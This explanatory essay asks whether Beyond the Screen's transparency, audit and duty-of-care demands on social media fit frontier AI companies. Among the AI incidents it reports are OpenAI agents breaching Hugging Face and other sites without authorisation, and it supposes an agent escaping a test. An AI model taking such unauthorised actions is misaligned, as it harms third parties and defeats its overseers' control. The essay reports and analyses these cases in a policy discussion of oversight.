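# Beyond the Screen's demands on social media platforms and whether they fit AI companies

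## What Beyond the Screen asks of social media companies

Beyond the Screen is a nonprofit that works to make social media safer and social media companies more open. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, launched it in September 2022, about a year after giving a large collection of the company's internal documents to journalists and US authorities. The movement she belongs to demands that social media companies disclose their internal research, give outside researchers access to data, submit to independent audits, assess the large-scale risks of their services and accept a legal duty of care.

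The demands grew out of experience with platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now have a similar advantage over everyone else, because only they can see most of what their products do. Whether the same remedies would work for AI companies depends largely on what each remedy was meant to fix.

### The 2021 disclosures

Haugen had worked at Google, Pinterest and Yelp on ranking algorithms, the software that decides which posts a person sees first. Facebook recruited her in 2019 to lead product work on civic misinformation, and she later moved to counter-espionage, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Frances Haugen*. In 2021 she gave documents to the Wall Street Journal and filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears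 Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021). WKNO's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026) puts the number of documents in the tens of thousands.

Many of them recorded harm that Facebook's own staff had measured. Branswell (2023) reports in *A leading advocate for responsible tech joins McGill* that one study found Instagram, which Facebook owns, worsened body image problems for one in three of the teenage girls who already had them. Haugen told the US Senate that 5 to 6% of 14-year-olds admitted to "problematic use", meaning they could not control their use and it was damaging their health or schoolwork. She also described a test in which employees found that Instagram's recommendations could lead a user from healthy recipes to content promoting anorexia.

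The figures on problematic use come from teenagers' own reports, and Haugen was guessing when she suggested that the true rate is much higher. The anorexia test is stronger evidence of how the software behaved, but it doesn't show how many users took that path. Meta, Facebook's parent company, denies that it puts its finances above its users' well-being. A reader who doubts all the studies can still accept Haugen's narrower complaint that nobody outside the company could examine them.

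A company can mislead with a correct number. Facebook reported a figure of 97% for its removal of hate speech. Haugen explained, in the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), that this was the share of removed posts that software had caught before users reported them. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 hateful posts and removes 40, of which its software caught 39 first. The company can report 97.5%, although it has removed only 4% of the hate speech. Haugen had seen internal estimates of 3 to 5% for Facebook.

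Outsiders could not work this out because Facebook assembles a different feed for each user. Haugen told POLITICO that before the disclosures, "each of us could only see what was on our own screen", a remark that gave the nonprofit its name. A parent with a pleasant feed can't tell from it what a 14-year-old sees, or what someone sees in Ethiopia, where Haugen said Facebook supported only two of six languages. An average across users would also hide the people at most risk. Facebook could sort users into segments by their interests, and Haugen told the British committee that 4% of those segments received 80% of the misinformation about Covid.

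Haugen preferred to compare Facebook with the tobacco industry. She pointed out in her *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) to the Senate that when manufacturers advertised filtered cigarettes as safer, scientists could test the cigarettes and refute the claim. Scientists could not test Facebook's ranking system this way because nobody could buy a copy of it.

### The nonprofit and its present state

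In June 2022, according to POLITICO, Haugen was trying to raise up to $5 million for Beyond the Screen, which had three full-time staff, including her. She planned to put pressure on social media companies by teaching lawyers what to look for when suing them. To give companies an incentive to protect their users, she planned to offer investors a way to score that protection, which they could add to their existing environmental and social standards. She also wanted to build an artificial social network for experiments.

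Her main partner at the launch that September was Project Liberty, an initiative of the businessman Frank McCourt, which worked through its McCourt Institute. The institute had committed $50 million over ten years to researchers in general, but the launch statement gives no figure for Beyond the Screen. The News International's *Facebook whistleblower launches nonprofit to take on big tech* also names Common Sense Media, a children's media group, as a collaborator.

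It is unclear how much the organisation finished. Rappler (2022) reported that it had started with an open-source database of the ways technology companies fail society. Ten months later, LoJacono (2023), in *Tech Policy Lab Partners With Beyond the Screen*, described student fellows from Duke and Georgetown universities working on a "forthcoming" wiki of harms and remedies. The Duke group was to bring one area of harm to a standard that others could copy (Duke Science & Society, *Examining Social Media Harms*). No published version of the wiki has been found. The simulated network was still only planned in June 2023, when Haugen told Branswell that she was getting the organisation started.

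In June 2026, Beyond the Screen's home page listed all three of its main projects under the heading "Previous projects". There is little sign that anyone has used them to hold a company to account, so they are best read as designs for doing so.

### Three projects for outsiders

The first project is a map of harms. The organisation called it "Duty of Care" at the launch and now calls it a standard of care. The newer name suits it better because, in law, a duty of care is the obligation itself, while the standard of care is how much a careful company would do. For each harm, the map was to list the "levers" that could reduce it and the different ways of using each one.

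Beyond the Screen's *Standard of Care* works through the case of children under 13. One lever is keeping them off a platform, which many campaigners want to do by checking identity documents. Companies fighting a California child-safety law argued that this was the only way, knowing that the public dislikes such checks. A technologist could suggest ten or fifteen others, such as looking for children who give their real age in a post or profile. A campaigner could use the map to answer a company that calls a remedy impossible, and a lawyer could use it to show a court what the company had not done. The organisation had funding only to test the method in three areas, which were harms to children and families, harms to national security, and harms related to content moderation.

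Haugen's evidence to the British committee includes a remedy that could have been another entry. If Alice posts something, Bob reshares it and Carol reshares it again, the platform could grey out the share button for the next person, who would have to copy and paste to pass it on. Nobody has to judge whether the post is true, so the remedy works in every language. Haugen claimed that it would do as much against misinformation as Facebook's whole fact-checking programme, while reducing growth by about 1%. Both estimates come from her reading of internal research, so outsiders can propose the remedy but, as usual, can't check how much it would reduce growth. The Integrity Institute's *Focus on Features* is a comparable public guide that lists kinds of harm alongside the design features that contribute to them.

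The second project, "minimum viable queries", deals with that difficulty. A query is a question put to a platform's data, and the project was to find the least data that companies must disclose for the public to oversee them. Each query would match a harm or lever on the map. For hate speech, an obvious query would be "What share of the hateful posts on the platform did the company remove?"

The queries in Beyond the Screen's *Minimum Viable Queries* were meant to let advertisers, investors or regulators test a company's reassurance against a measure that the company had not picked. The paper's example is the advertiser boycott of Facebook in the summer of 2020. Beyond the Screen says the boycott collapsed after Facebook announced that it had solved hate speech, because nobody had independent data to contradict it. Other factors may also have weakened the boycott.

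The simulated social network was meant to let people study platforms without a platform's permission. Students would change a recommendation system and see how this affected the spread of hate speech, and academics would run their own experiments. Beyond the Screen's *Simulated Social Network* adds that outsiders could use it to confirm the claims in the harms map. The network was also meant for training. Beyond the Screen's *Key Issues* estimates that perhaps a few hundred people in the world understood these algorithms deeply when Haugen testified, and nearly all of them had learned inside the companies.

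A simulation can show that a design choice can cause a harm, given certain assumptions about how people behave, but it can't show how often Instagram caused that harm last year. An outsider needs Instagram's data to find that out, so the simulator could never have replaced the queries.

### The five demands

Beyond the Screen's projects were meant to support only two of the five demands. The queries were meant to support researcher access, and the map was meant to make the duty of care concrete. The other three demands come from Haugen's testimony, and other groups have developed all five in their own ways.

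Disclosure of internal research means that a company publishes its studies, tests and incident records on its own products. Haugen proposed to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that Facebook publish its research a year late, which would give it time to fix what it found. Her example was XCheck, a programme that let more than 5 million favoured accounts skip ordinary safety checks. She said Facebook had lied about it to its own oversight board. She also thought Facebook feared that shareholders would sue if it volunteered damaging facts. If she is right, a voluntary scheme would fail even with well-meaning managers, so the law would have to compel disclosure.

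Researcher access means that people outside the company can obtain its data or test its systems, and choose their own questions. Twitter offered a model in 2021. Haugen described a "firehose" that released 10% of public tweets, which researchers used to find covert influence campaigns. Facebook usually objected on privacy grounds. Haugen replied that it could release only posts that thousands of people had already seen, and report on numbered groups of users without identifying anyone. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) has since proposed a similar minimum standard, limited to four categories of highly influential public data, and concedes that this lowers the privacy risk without removing it.

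An independent audit is narrower, because an outside body checks a particular claim or the company's compliance with a particular rule. In her *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021) to the House of Representatives, Haugen asked for the ability to audit what Facebook tells the public. Facebook promises, for example, to keep under-13s off its services. Haugen told the US Senate that Facebook could work out users' real ages in retrospect, and that in some cohorts 10 to 15% of ten-year-olds had been on Facebook or Instagram. An auditor with the same records could check every year how well Facebook was keeping its promise.

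A systemic risk assessment is a company's written analysis of the large-scale harms its service may cause. Haugen supported making these assessments compulsory but expected little from them unless the regulator set standards, because Facebook "will give you a bad one if it can". She wanted each assessment to report results for separate groups of users, so that a company could not use averages to hide harm to particular groups. She also wanted the regulator to collect reports of harm from the public and raise them with the company. She gave the example of self-harm content. When asked which teenagers saw the most of it, Facebook had reportedly said that it did not track this.

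A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users or others. If a platform knows that its recommendations lead users from recipes to anorexia content, a reasonable step might be to change them. Before Haugen's disclosures, Woods and Perrin's *Online harm reduction* (2019) proposed a statutory duty enforced by a regulator. In *Online Harms And A Statutory Duty Of Care (archive)*, Carnegie UK, the foundation that published their work, credits its programme with influencing Britain's Online Safety Act. Some campaigners find that act too weak. The Molly Rose Foundation (2026), a British suicide-prevention charity, wants a broader duty that judges companies by outcomes, and it counts AI chatbots among the services that cause harm.

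The MP Darren Jones raised with Haugen the concern that the word "foreseeable" could let a company stop studying harm and then claim that it had foreseen none. Haugen shared the worry and suggested placing public-interest researchers inside the company for a couple of years at a time, and letting outsiders require it to track a harm it would prefer to ignore. A duty of care therefore depends on the other demands, because without an outside source of knowledge it gives a company a reason not to study harm.

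### The Digital Services Act and frontier AI

Three of the five demands are already law in the European Union. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires the largest online platforms to assess their systemic risks, undergo independent audits and, under Article 40, which Bruns describes, give data to researchers who study those risks. Platforms must also take steps to reduce the risks they find, which comes close to a duty of care, but the act does not require them to publish their internal research routinely. Haugen called the act "a generational law" in her interview with Branswell.

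Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer a medical question or serve as a companion. Unlike a social platform, which mostly distributes what its users post, a model produces the words itself.

Beyond the Screen has no published programme for AI companies. Its June 2026 home page mentions only social platforms, El País described it that year as an organisation for more transparent social media, and there is no sign of a change in later news coverage. Haugen has personally taken up AI. WKNO reports that in an October 2026 broadcast she called helping whistleblowers the best hope of reining it in.

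## Views on whether the demands fit AI companies

Of the writers who have compared AI companies with social media companies, some would apply the demands largely unchanged, others would rework them first, and the rest think social media is the wrong model, though for different reasons. One of these wants AI labs to run like nuclear power plants, while another thinks the dangers of AI are too ordinary to justify special rules.

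### Applying the demands as they stand

In June 2026 Haugen told El País that it had become normal for teenagers to have AI friends. She said that Character.ai, a site offering chatbot companions, boasts that people spend a median of two hours a day with them. In her view, these companions are sycophants that companies design to keep users isolated and on the system. She said that if the debate over social networks does not extend to AI companions, "we will see many of the same problems repeat".

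The two-hour figure shows heavy use, not harm. But a company that benefits from long sessions has little reason to check whether they cause harm, which was part of her complaint about Facebook.

In October, while promoting *The Social Reckoning*, a film about her disclosures, Haugen said in *The Facebook whistleblower behind 'The Social Reckoning'* (Nolan, 2026) that the law should require independent audits across the AI industry, just as outside auditors are entitled to review banks' books. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company would do the same, but Haugen wants to make this compulsory.

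She acknowledged that AI companies publish far more research on their products than Facebook did, but questioned whether that research reflects what happens inside the companies. In a 2023 exchange with Matsakis in *10 Minute Text*, she had called the platforms' transparency reports "grossly misleading".

She called for audits, but in the broadcast that WKNO carried she also placed hope in whistleblowers. The two positions are compatible if the public has to rely on whistleblowers until a law gives auditors their powers. She had explained this hope earlier, when discussing social media, in GZERO Media's *Whistleblowers & how to activate a new era of digital accountability*. She argued that technology would keep changing faster than governments could respond, and that the best way to narrow the gap was to encourage employees to speak out and give them stronger legal protection.

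Employees take a large risk when they do. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers that autumn for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Koch, who works with AI whistleblowers, cites OpenAI's firings as a reason not to let companies police themselves in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026).

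Haugen does not want a pause in AI development. "Slowing down just means whoever doesn't want to slow down wins," she told Nolan, adding that nobody had ever been able to check a prohibition properly. That objection also applies to audits, although a country can at least force its own companies to open their records. Other platform veterans disagree. Claims Journal's *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children* (2026) reports that the founder of Google's trust and safety team called for a slowdown in September 2026 and warned that AI could harm children more than social media did.

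Belli co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team at a time when platforms let outside researchers see internal data and could shut them out again at will. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), he concludes that the law has to provide for outside checks, which current AI laws mostly leave to the companies themselves. His model is European food law, which defines what counts as safe, makes businesses legally responsible for selling safe food, and has national authorities take samples to check.

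Belli's second lesson is about privacy. Most privacy laws arrived after the platforms had settled on their business models. A social platform had to guess that someone who looked at dog pictures might own a dog and need a vet, but people tell chatbots such things directly, along with their medical details and secrets. The third lesson is about incentives. Belli recalls critics' argument that recommendation systems built for engagement led users down "rabbit holes."

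Inspecting chatbots the way food is inspected would also require an agreed definition of what to test for. Haugen makes a similar comparison about Meta in Connor's *Facebook whistleblower*, where she says that any environmentalist can scrape the paint off a mug and find lead in it. Nobody has agreed what the equivalent of lead would be in a chatbot's two-hour conversation with a lonely 14-year-old.

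Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier made an early version of the case in 2024, in Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*. They list five attributes of social media that harmed society (advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolisation) and find all five in AI. Lock-in makes a service hard to leave. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, and they may stay with a chatbot because it has information about their habits or they think of it as a friend.

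Sanders and Schneier also warned that users would struggle to tell whether a chatbot had mentioned a product because it was a good answer or because the manufacturer had paid. That warning remains relevant, since Belli notes that OpenAI now shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users. Concerns about virality apply less directly to AI, because a chatbot can write a thousand false posts but still needs a social network to spread them.

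Their remedies overlap only partly with the five demands. They want transparency rules and penalties, but they call antitrust law the government's biggest point of leverage and would like governments to build their own AI tools.

Everyone in this camp assumes that the harm arises because the companies profit from their users' attention or data and nobody outside can check them. If so, it matters little whether the product is a feed or a chatbot. The assumption fits AI companions well, but it fits a model that helps somebody write malware much less well, because that harm falls on strangers and the company gains almost nothing from it.

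The camp also can't point to a clear success on social media. Haugen told El País that people may be worse off than when she leaked the documents. She said Meta hired many safety staff after 2021, but then Elon Musk bought Twitter and fired its safety team without suffering for it, and other companies followed his lead. She also thinks nobody has fully used the powers in the Digital Services Act. She may be right to blame weak enforcement, but that leaves AI regulators without a working example to copy.

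### Reworking the demands first

In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024), Ruth Appel, a communication researcher at Stanford, compares social media feature by feature with generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request). Appel calls social media an "imperfect analogy" for generative AI. A version for the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, *Position: Generative AI Regulation Can Learn from Social Media Regulation*, makes the same four recommendations.

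Her comparison covers 21 features, of which the two technologies share 12. Both record what users do and adapt to them over time. Both hide their workings behind a simple interface and reach decisions that even experts often can't explain. Both also moderate content, which means that the company influences what may appear. They differ on the other nine:

| Feature | Generative AI | Social media |
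|---|---|---|
| The user converses with the system itself | Yes | No |
| The system connects users to one another | No | Yes |
| Use takes the form of a dialogue | Yes | No |
| The system usually presents one output at a time | Yes | No |
| The system serves content endlessly | No | Yes |
| The system has many different functions | Yes | No |
| Most moderation is invisible to the user | Yes | No |
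| Moderation happens before the user sees the content | Yes | No |
| Users can send and receive at the same time | No | Yes |

The two rows on moderation matter most for outside checks. People can notice when Facebook removes their posts, but a chatbot user may never learn that the chatbot avoided an answer, because its developer trained it in advance to do so. Platforms can usefully disclose a list of removed posts, but there is no exact counterpart for a chatbot. Outsiders would have to see the rules the developer trained it on or ask it a large number of test questions.

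Testing is also harder. Appel points out that generative models are probabilistic, so the same question can produce different answers. An auditor who sees one safe answer therefore learns little about how the model will answer that question at other times.

Appel still concludes that, for regulation, these are mostly differences of degree, not kind. Counting features can't establish that, because some matter far more than others. Her conclusion is also easier to reach because she compares the two technologies as media and asks how companies moderate content. Her list therefore leaves out systems that act on their own, such as an agent that writes and runs software. The difference in how the companies make money has also shrunk since 2024, when she could say that AI companies leaned towards subscriptions while most platforms relied on advertising.

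She first recommends countering bias and the perception of it. In 2024 Google's Gemini model produced images of racially diverse Nazis, and critics accused it of the same anti-conservative bias they had alleged at Facebook for years. The remedies she suggests include oversight boards, public input into the rules models follow, audits like those the DSA requires, and researcher access. She finds the platforms' own access schemes "helpful but imperfect", and would improve them by giving researchers lasting access, permission to publish and legal protection.

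She also recommends that AI companies build larger trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse and harmful content, and work on particular concerns such as elections and young people's wellbeing. She says they should employ social scientists as well as engineers, because the effects of a chatbot depend on how people use it. They should also hire people with local knowledge of countries outside the United States.

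Appel's proposals cover only part of what Haugen asked for. She supports transparency, access and audits, but treats liability as an unsettled legal question and does not propose a duty of care.

Antonina Vykhrest, who used to work on safety at TikTok, takes the differences more seriously. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025), Vykhrest calls the potential harm "qualitatively different". Frontier AI systems produce their own content and also "decide and act". AI labs also supply general-purpose models to other firms, which build products on them. If a companion app harms a child, the lab and the app's maker may each hold only part of the relevant records.

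She thinks the demands about how a company organises its safety work also fit AI companies. Child development experts should help design products for minors, not just test them at the end. The company should assess risks before it builds anything, involve the communities most likely to be harmed, and publish its test results, including the failures. It should also prepare to detect harms that nobody predicted. She is less keen on copying social media laws. Governments wrote some of them in a crisis, and she describes Germany's law on illegal online speech, NetzDG, as too blunt.

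Vykhrest believes that a company that hides problems to avoid liability will "inevitably" regret it, because leaks will expose the problems. Facebook's history supports this only in part. Haugen exposed its studies by photographing her screen, but nobody knows how many companies have hidden problems that no employee leaked.

Both writers assume that the useful part of platform regulation is its procedures, which a company can follow whatever harm it wants to prevent. That seems right for incident reports and researchers' freedom to publish. It is less certain for Vykhrest's advice to respond to harms as they emerge, which works only if there is time to try again after the first failure.

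### Social media as the wrong model

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects to rules that judge AI by the harm each product does. The same general knowledge makes a model a good tutor for a child and a useful assistant for a criminal, so a developer can't remove the danger without reducing the benefit. Under liability rules, only the harm counts, so a company can't answer one injured person's claim by pointing to all the people its system has helped.

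Leicht's second argument is about agents. A user who misuses an ordinary tool is at fault, while the maker is at fault if the tool causes harm when used as advertised. An agent that works for many users on vague instructions fits neither case. Leicht fears that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was, could stop companies from releasing agents at all.

He then uses social media to argue against regulating AI product by product. If smartphones and social apps damaged teenagers' mental health, the damage came from their combined spread rather than from any single release, so a regulator who examined each product in turn would have found nothing to stop. Product rules also miss models that a lab uses only internally.

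Leicht would rather regulate what goes into AI, including the companies that build it and the control of data, computing power and models. In return, he would accept "some preventable near-future harms", such as scams. He supports transparency requirements, so his objections apply much more to the duty of care than to disclosure. But he objects mainly to strict liability, whereas a company can meet a duty of care by taking reasonable steps. His smartphone example might even support systemic risk assessment, which looks at a whole service rather than one release, but one company's assessment would still miss the combined effect of several companies.

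Unlike Leicht, who worries about rules that demand too much, David Robinson worries that AI companies take too little care. He was responsible for the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in October 2026 with an essay in The Atlantic. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error".

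Trial and error here means releasing a product, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. Robinson objects that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny) and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He cites a case in which OpenAI's own agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that Robinson wants labs to have the "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" of a nuclear plant, so that no single human mistake could lead to disaster.

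Robinson was criticising OpenAI, not social media regulation, but his argument counts against the platform model because most of Haugen's remedies rely on finding harm after launch. It does not count against outside checks as such, since nuclear plants have inspectors too. The News International reports that Chen blames the culture more than any missing rule, although his headline makes him sound like an advocate of new regulation. His own job is evidence for the reported view, because he led the writing of the public reports on each launch and still concluded that the company was not careful enough.

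OpenAI replied that it is tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Robinson wrote that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." A difficulty with his proposal is that nuclear engineers know in some detail how a plant fails, as well as how to run one, while nobody yet knows in that detail how advanced AI fails.

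Milton Mueller would dispute Robinson's premise that AI failures will soon be too large to learn from. In March 2025, he reviewed a draft report on AI, requested by California's governor, for the Internet Governance Project. The draft warned of malicious uses such as voice cloning and malware, of malfunctions, and of wider effects such as job losses. Mueller replied that these are the same kinds of harm that people have debated for years about the internet and social media. He argued that regulators should therefore make rules for particular uses, such as flight control, and not for models in general.

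Mueller accepts the comparison with social media more fully than anyone else in this section, but draws the opposite lesson from it. He doubts that anyone could have prevented the internet's problems by acting early. The draft described a missed opportunity to secure the internet in the 1970s, but Mueller pointed out that the internet protocol did not yet exist in 1975. He thinks regulators can look ahead three or four years at most, and rejects the confidence of Sanders and Schneier, who wrote of AI's harms that "this time, we know it's all coming".

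Mueller also wrote that there was no evidence that frontier models were a game-changer for such harms. Events since then have weakened that claim. Breaking into a company's computers is an old crime, and ordinarily a person chooses the target, but in the Hugging Face case OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation.

Mueller's argument against foresight is stronger, but several of the demands don't depend on foresight. Facebook did not need to predict anything to publish studies it had already done. Mueller himself welcomes a "safe harbor" for outside researchers, which would protect them from bans and lawsuits when they test AI models for safety flaws.

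### Two questions that divide them

One disagreement is about whether outsiders can learn what matters. AI is in one respect easier to study than Facebook's ranking system was, because the public can use most major models in some form and researchers can test them if the companies permit it. But Belli points out that researchers can't see other people's conversations, and testing a public chatbot doesn't cover the models Leicht worries about, which a lab uses only internally.

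Robinson's complaint is about how much care a company takes as it rushes towards its next launch, which is even harder to observe. Someone who reads only the published reports would probably miss it, but an auditor with an employee's access might notice it. This is a good reason for Haugen to put her hopes in auditors and whistleblowers, who both see the company from inside.

The other disagreement is whether checks and liability can work before the harm becomes irreversible. Haugen told El País that Instagram operated for close to 15 years before it faced serious legal consequences, while OpenAI faced wrongful-death suits within about three years of releasing ChatGPT. OpenAI was sued much sooner, but each suit followed a death. Mueller expects people to adapt to AI's problems as they arise, as they did with the internet. Robinson thinks the failures are becoming too serious for that.

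These views may be right about different harms. A companion app that makes teenagers lonelier does so over months and leaves records, so a court or regulator can still force changes that protect later users. An agent that escapes from a test might do its worst damage within hours, before a court or regulator could respond.

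## What AI companies know and who else may see it

Auditors and whistleblowers can report only what a company has studied or recorded. A company that expects its findings to leak can publish them first or stop producing them. Former Meta researchers say the company did the latter after Haugen's disclosures. AI companies have a more mixed record.

### Disclosing more or studying less

Haugen says Meta improved for a while after 2021 and then retreated. Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*, writes that nobody has held Meta to account in the five years since 2021.

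In September 2025 former Meta researchers told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company had suppressed research on children who used its virtual-reality headsets. One of them was Cayce Savage, the only researcher on headset users who specialised in young people. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, she says that Meta's lawyers rejected topics as too "sensitive" or "risky", including what harms children were experiencing. She says the lawyers also edited survey questions, removed information from reports and controlled who could read them. She collected evidence from public app reviews because the lawyers would not let her do original research on such harms.

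Meta denies this. A spokeswoman told the Washington Post that the researchers had "stitched together" a few examples to fit a false narrative. The company says its lawyers give advice but never edit results, and that it changed its research rules after Haugen's disclosures to keep the work accurate. It also says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Savage replies that approving a study is not the same as doing it. Meta approved her proposal for research on how to establish users' real ages, then dropped it.

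Savage joined the virtual-reality division in January 2022, a few months after the disclosures, so she had little chance to see how it worked before them. An internal document that she discusses is better evidence of a change. In it, Meta told staff that the company had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics". Meta treated doing the research as a risk, as well as sharing it, which suggests that it was worried about more than leaks.

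OpenAI has voluntarily published some unwelcome results. In March 2025 it released two studies with the MIT Media Lab on ChatGPT and emotional well-being. One followed about 1,000 people for four weeks and found that those who spent the most time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the time people spent chatting, so lonely people may have chatted more to begin with. Facebook's research on teenage girls had similar weaknesses, but the company kept it private until it was leaked.

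A company that publishes one awkward study can still hold back others. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, lists 22 cases from AI and technology companies, including an allegation that OpenAI suppressed internal research on AI's economic harms. AIWI worked from public reports and did not ask the companies for their side, so the allegation still needs to be verified. AIWI also reports that xAI, Musk's AI company, had only two or three people in its safety organisation for most of 2025, so few that it would have had little research to suppress.

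### The incidents and dismissals of 2026

OpenAI has been slower to disclose incidents than studies. In July 2026 its agents breached Hugging Face's systems, the case Robinson cited when he resigned. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. In September, news organisations reported further incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. OpenAI had kept quiet about at least one of them for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

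These incidents became known partly because they happened on other people's computers, where the owners or investigators could find traces. An agent that misbehaved entirely inside OpenAI's systems would leave no traces for outsiders to find, so the public would depend on OpenAI or one of its employees to report it.

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which became public in October, drew more attention than an ordinary personnel dispute would have. All three worked on safety, and Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. Shortly before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

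OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers replied that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because of a mistake by OpenAI's IT staff, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

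Outsiders can't know whether the three broke a reasonable rule without reading the confidential messages, so the case does not settle Koch's argument against self-policing. But whoever was right, employees who want to keep their jobs are safest saying less to an evaluator if they can't tell how much they are allowed to say.

### Dangers that break no law

US law would not necessarily protect an employee who went to the government instead. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that there is no single federal whistleblower law. Congress has passed separate laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing, including one for financial fraud after Enron collapsed. Most state laws protect only people who report lawbreaking, though New York's goes further.

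Haugen could use one of the existing routes because she argued that Facebook had misled its investors, which is a matter for the financial regulator. An engineer who thinks a new model could help somebody attack a power station may have no such argument. If no law forbids the company to build the model, the engineer has no violation to report. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap, and about confidentiality agreements, in an open letter in June 2024. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage.

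California's SB 53 protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but it sets a high bar, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and companies could not force their cases into private arbitration. Congress has not passed it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill that would also protect contractors.

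Suppose an employee finds that a chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous insulin doses to diabetics, and expects this to injure about ten people. That falls below California's threshold, but would probably qualify under Grassley's bill. If the employee instead thinks long conversations are making teenagers lonelier, the problem may affect far more people, but a court could find the danger too diffuse to be "specific". Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* quotes a policy analyst, Iskander Haykel, who similarly questions whether public health would cover the risks of AI persuasion. The bill would therefore help most with sudden physical dangers, and less with slow harms like those Haugen exposed.

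Companies also have their own reporting channels. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over its confidentiality agreements. Transformer points out that reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. Savage similarly complained that lawyers responsible for limiting Meta's risk had power over the research.

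### Checking one published figure

A figure that a company publishes voluntarily can still be impossible to check. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Multiplying the two gives:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

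To check this, an outsider would need the number of users, OpenAI's definition of a sign of suicidal planning, and the error rate of the software that looks for these signs, which is harder to establish. If the software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who show no such signs, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms among 800 million people, and only 400,000 of the 1.2 million flagged users would be real cases. If it also missed half of the real cases, the true total would be about 800,000. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures considerably because these conversations are so rare.

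Haugen's nonprofit designed its minimum viable queries for this kind of problem. It has not published one for chatbots. As an illustration, a query for this harm might read:

> How many adults and how many minors used ChatGPT in each week of the last quarter, and how many in each group did OpenAI's software flag for signs of suicidal planning? When independent clinicians read a random sample of flagged and unflagged users' conversations, how often did they disagree with the software?

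Answering the second part would intrude more on users' privacy. On the assumptions above, the software would miss about 400,000 people a week, or one in every 2,000 unflagged users. Clinicians who read the private messages of 10,000 unflagged users would therefore expect to find about five people in danger.

### Models and conversations

A released chatbot is easier to test than a feed, but researchers have found ways to test feeds too. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* how they ran invented accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US election and the 2025 German election, and recorded every post the two services sent to those accounts.

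A researcher could similarly write to a chatbot as an invented lonely 14-year-old. The answers would show how the model responds to that script, but not how many real teenagers send such messages or what happens after three months of daily conversation. Much of the relevant material on a social network is public, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* relies on that. Its four categories cover widely seen posts, advertising and the accounts of politicians, businesses and other public figures. Private chatbot conversations fit none of them, so an outside auditor may have to ask users to donate their chats, as Belli notes.

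Donated chats are a useful source, but the people who donate them may differ from those who don't. Somebody who is ashamed of depending on a chatbot, for instance, is unlikely to share their chats. Chats from a few thousand volunteers therefore can't replace a random sample of the company's records for questions such as how common suicidal planning is.

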